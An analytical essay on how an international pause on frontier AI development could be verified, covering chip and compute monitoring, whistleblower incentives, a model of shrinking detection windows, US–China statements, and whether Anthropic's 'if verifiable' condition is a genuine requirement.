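Counting chips does not show what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to find out. Security features inside a chip could record its activity, devices on the network could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure electricity use. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted.

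Inspectors would aim to account for nearly all the time the chips were available. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 would allow about 3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a third of the draft treaty's limit, but over four months, monthly gaps of that size would add up to enough to hide a violation.

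Inspectors could also physically restrict the chips by dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models for users, but the groups could not be combined efficiently for a large training run.

Most of these methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of a tamper-proof monitoring device could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips, but they expected most technical approaches to need years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but warned that governments could probably get around the devices until the research was done. They considered only projects that used thousands of chips for months, so their methods would not detect the small experiments that produce many new algorithms.

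It is even harder to detect AI models doing AI research. Software could scan what people ask the models and what the models produce, as companies already do for other forbidden uses. Scher thinks it would be easy to scan for AI research too, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the software covered every chip.

### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. In principle, an employee could report any kind of violation, including a secret data centre or a new algorithm. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

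A hidden project is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. Suppose that each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) in a project of 200 people, but 18 per cent in a project of 20. A government could lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff.

Verification will probably get harder as AI takes over more research. One reason is that secret projects would need fewer people. Scher puts the number of people who can advance frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview and monitor. If AI systems did the work instead, a secret project would need chips but hardly any researchers. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the copies they know about.

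### How quickly inspectors would have to find a violation

Slow reporting can work for climate agreements because one year's excess emissions make only a small difference to the climate. But a secret AI project could overtake a paused rival before an annual report arrived.

Gan's model shows why the time available would also shrink. In his example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and total computing power doubles every six months, so after two years a cheat could catch up in less than six months. Inspectors would have to monitor more and more closely, and by the nineteenth month the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth.

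Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement. If both countries continued safety research under verification, the pause could last about 25 months, because each would have more to gain from keeping it. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. But the direction of the result is plausible and suggests that a long pause would need limits on new chips as well as on training. Even the longest of these periods is well short of the five years that Plan A requires.

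### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials have supported talking to China about AI but not slowing down. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

When asked about the essay the next day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). This was not quite a rejection of a mutual slowdown, because Amodei had also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and a Chinese official could object to those and still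 be willing to discuss a pause on equal terms.

Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House summary, as he reported it, did not mention a pause. The channel could still be useful during a pause, since a government that suspected cheating would want to ask questions before restarting its own programme. But it relies on voluntary disclosure of incidents, and a country secretly breaking an agreement would not report itself.

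Commentators differ on how far the US and Chinese governments might cooperate. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, argues that China is unlikely to join a pause and has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt the American lead. He also notes that Anthropic's June essay never mentions China when it discusses a pause. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that some experts see room for cooperation on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

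The commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai identifies military secrecy as another difficulty. In May the US Department of Defense announced agreements to run eight companies' AI technology on its classified networks, where foreign inspectors would have little chance of seeing the work. The commentary also notes that there is no agreed verification standard and no independent body to apply one.

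### Two ways to read "if verifiable"

In February 2026 Amodei said he would accept a slowdown that both sides could enforce and verify. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that in December he said the United States should pause only if China did too, and that he put the chances of a global pause at "very low" but added that "we should try". A week earlier he had called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

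The condition can be read in two ways, which predict different behaviour. It may be a real requirement that research and negotiation could meet. A cynic would say that nobody will ever declare it met, so a company can support a pause without giving anything up.

| | A requirement to be met | A condition that never holds | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | A budget, a team and deadlines | General support for research | Promised research and meetings in June, without a budget, team size or deadline |
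| Standard of proof | Set in advance | Left open, or raised as methods improve | None in the June essay |
| Access | Trials at the company's own data centres | Secrecy takes priority | Admitted outside evaluators, but redacted much of METR's evidence |
| Judge | Proposed in advance | Each developer decides for itself | None proposed |

This record fits the cynical reading somewhat better, mainly because Anthropic has not explained what evidence would satisfy it. But the outside evaluators are a real step, and six months is a short time to design the kind of verification that took nuclear powers decades. The technical obstacles are also genuine, and researchers with no financial stake in Anthropic agree that nobody can yet detect small research projects or be sure of finding every hidden data centre.

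Those obstacles affect some kinds of pause more than others. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given enough political will, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Governments could start verifying a halt to the largest training runs at declared sites with inspectors and cameras, but they could not start that way with a ban on all research that might improve AI. "Verifiable" is therefore a fairly modest requirement for the first kind of pause and perhaps an impossible one for the second, and Anthropic has not specified which kind it means.

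Whether anyone could check a pause also depends on where the developers are. If only American developers paused, US officials could use subpoenas, inspections and whistleblower laws without China's permission. The fear of Chinese competition would still be an objection to pausing without China, but it is not a reason to think nobody could check on OpenAI or Google.

A company that wanted to meet the condition could start before any government agreed to a pause. It could name the largest training run it would still allow, let inspectors chosen by a rival monitor one of its clusters, and publish the error rate it would accept. Baker and colleagues list such voluntary trials among the work that verification still needs. The trials would cost little compared with a frontier training run and would be useful even if the first results were poor.

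Progress on verification would also help show which reading is right. If the methods improved and Anthropic meant its condition seriously, "we expect that we would" should become "we will". If Anthropic added a new condition instead, it would be repeating what the European Commission did in 2010, when it added domestic cost to the tests for a 30 per cent emissions cut.
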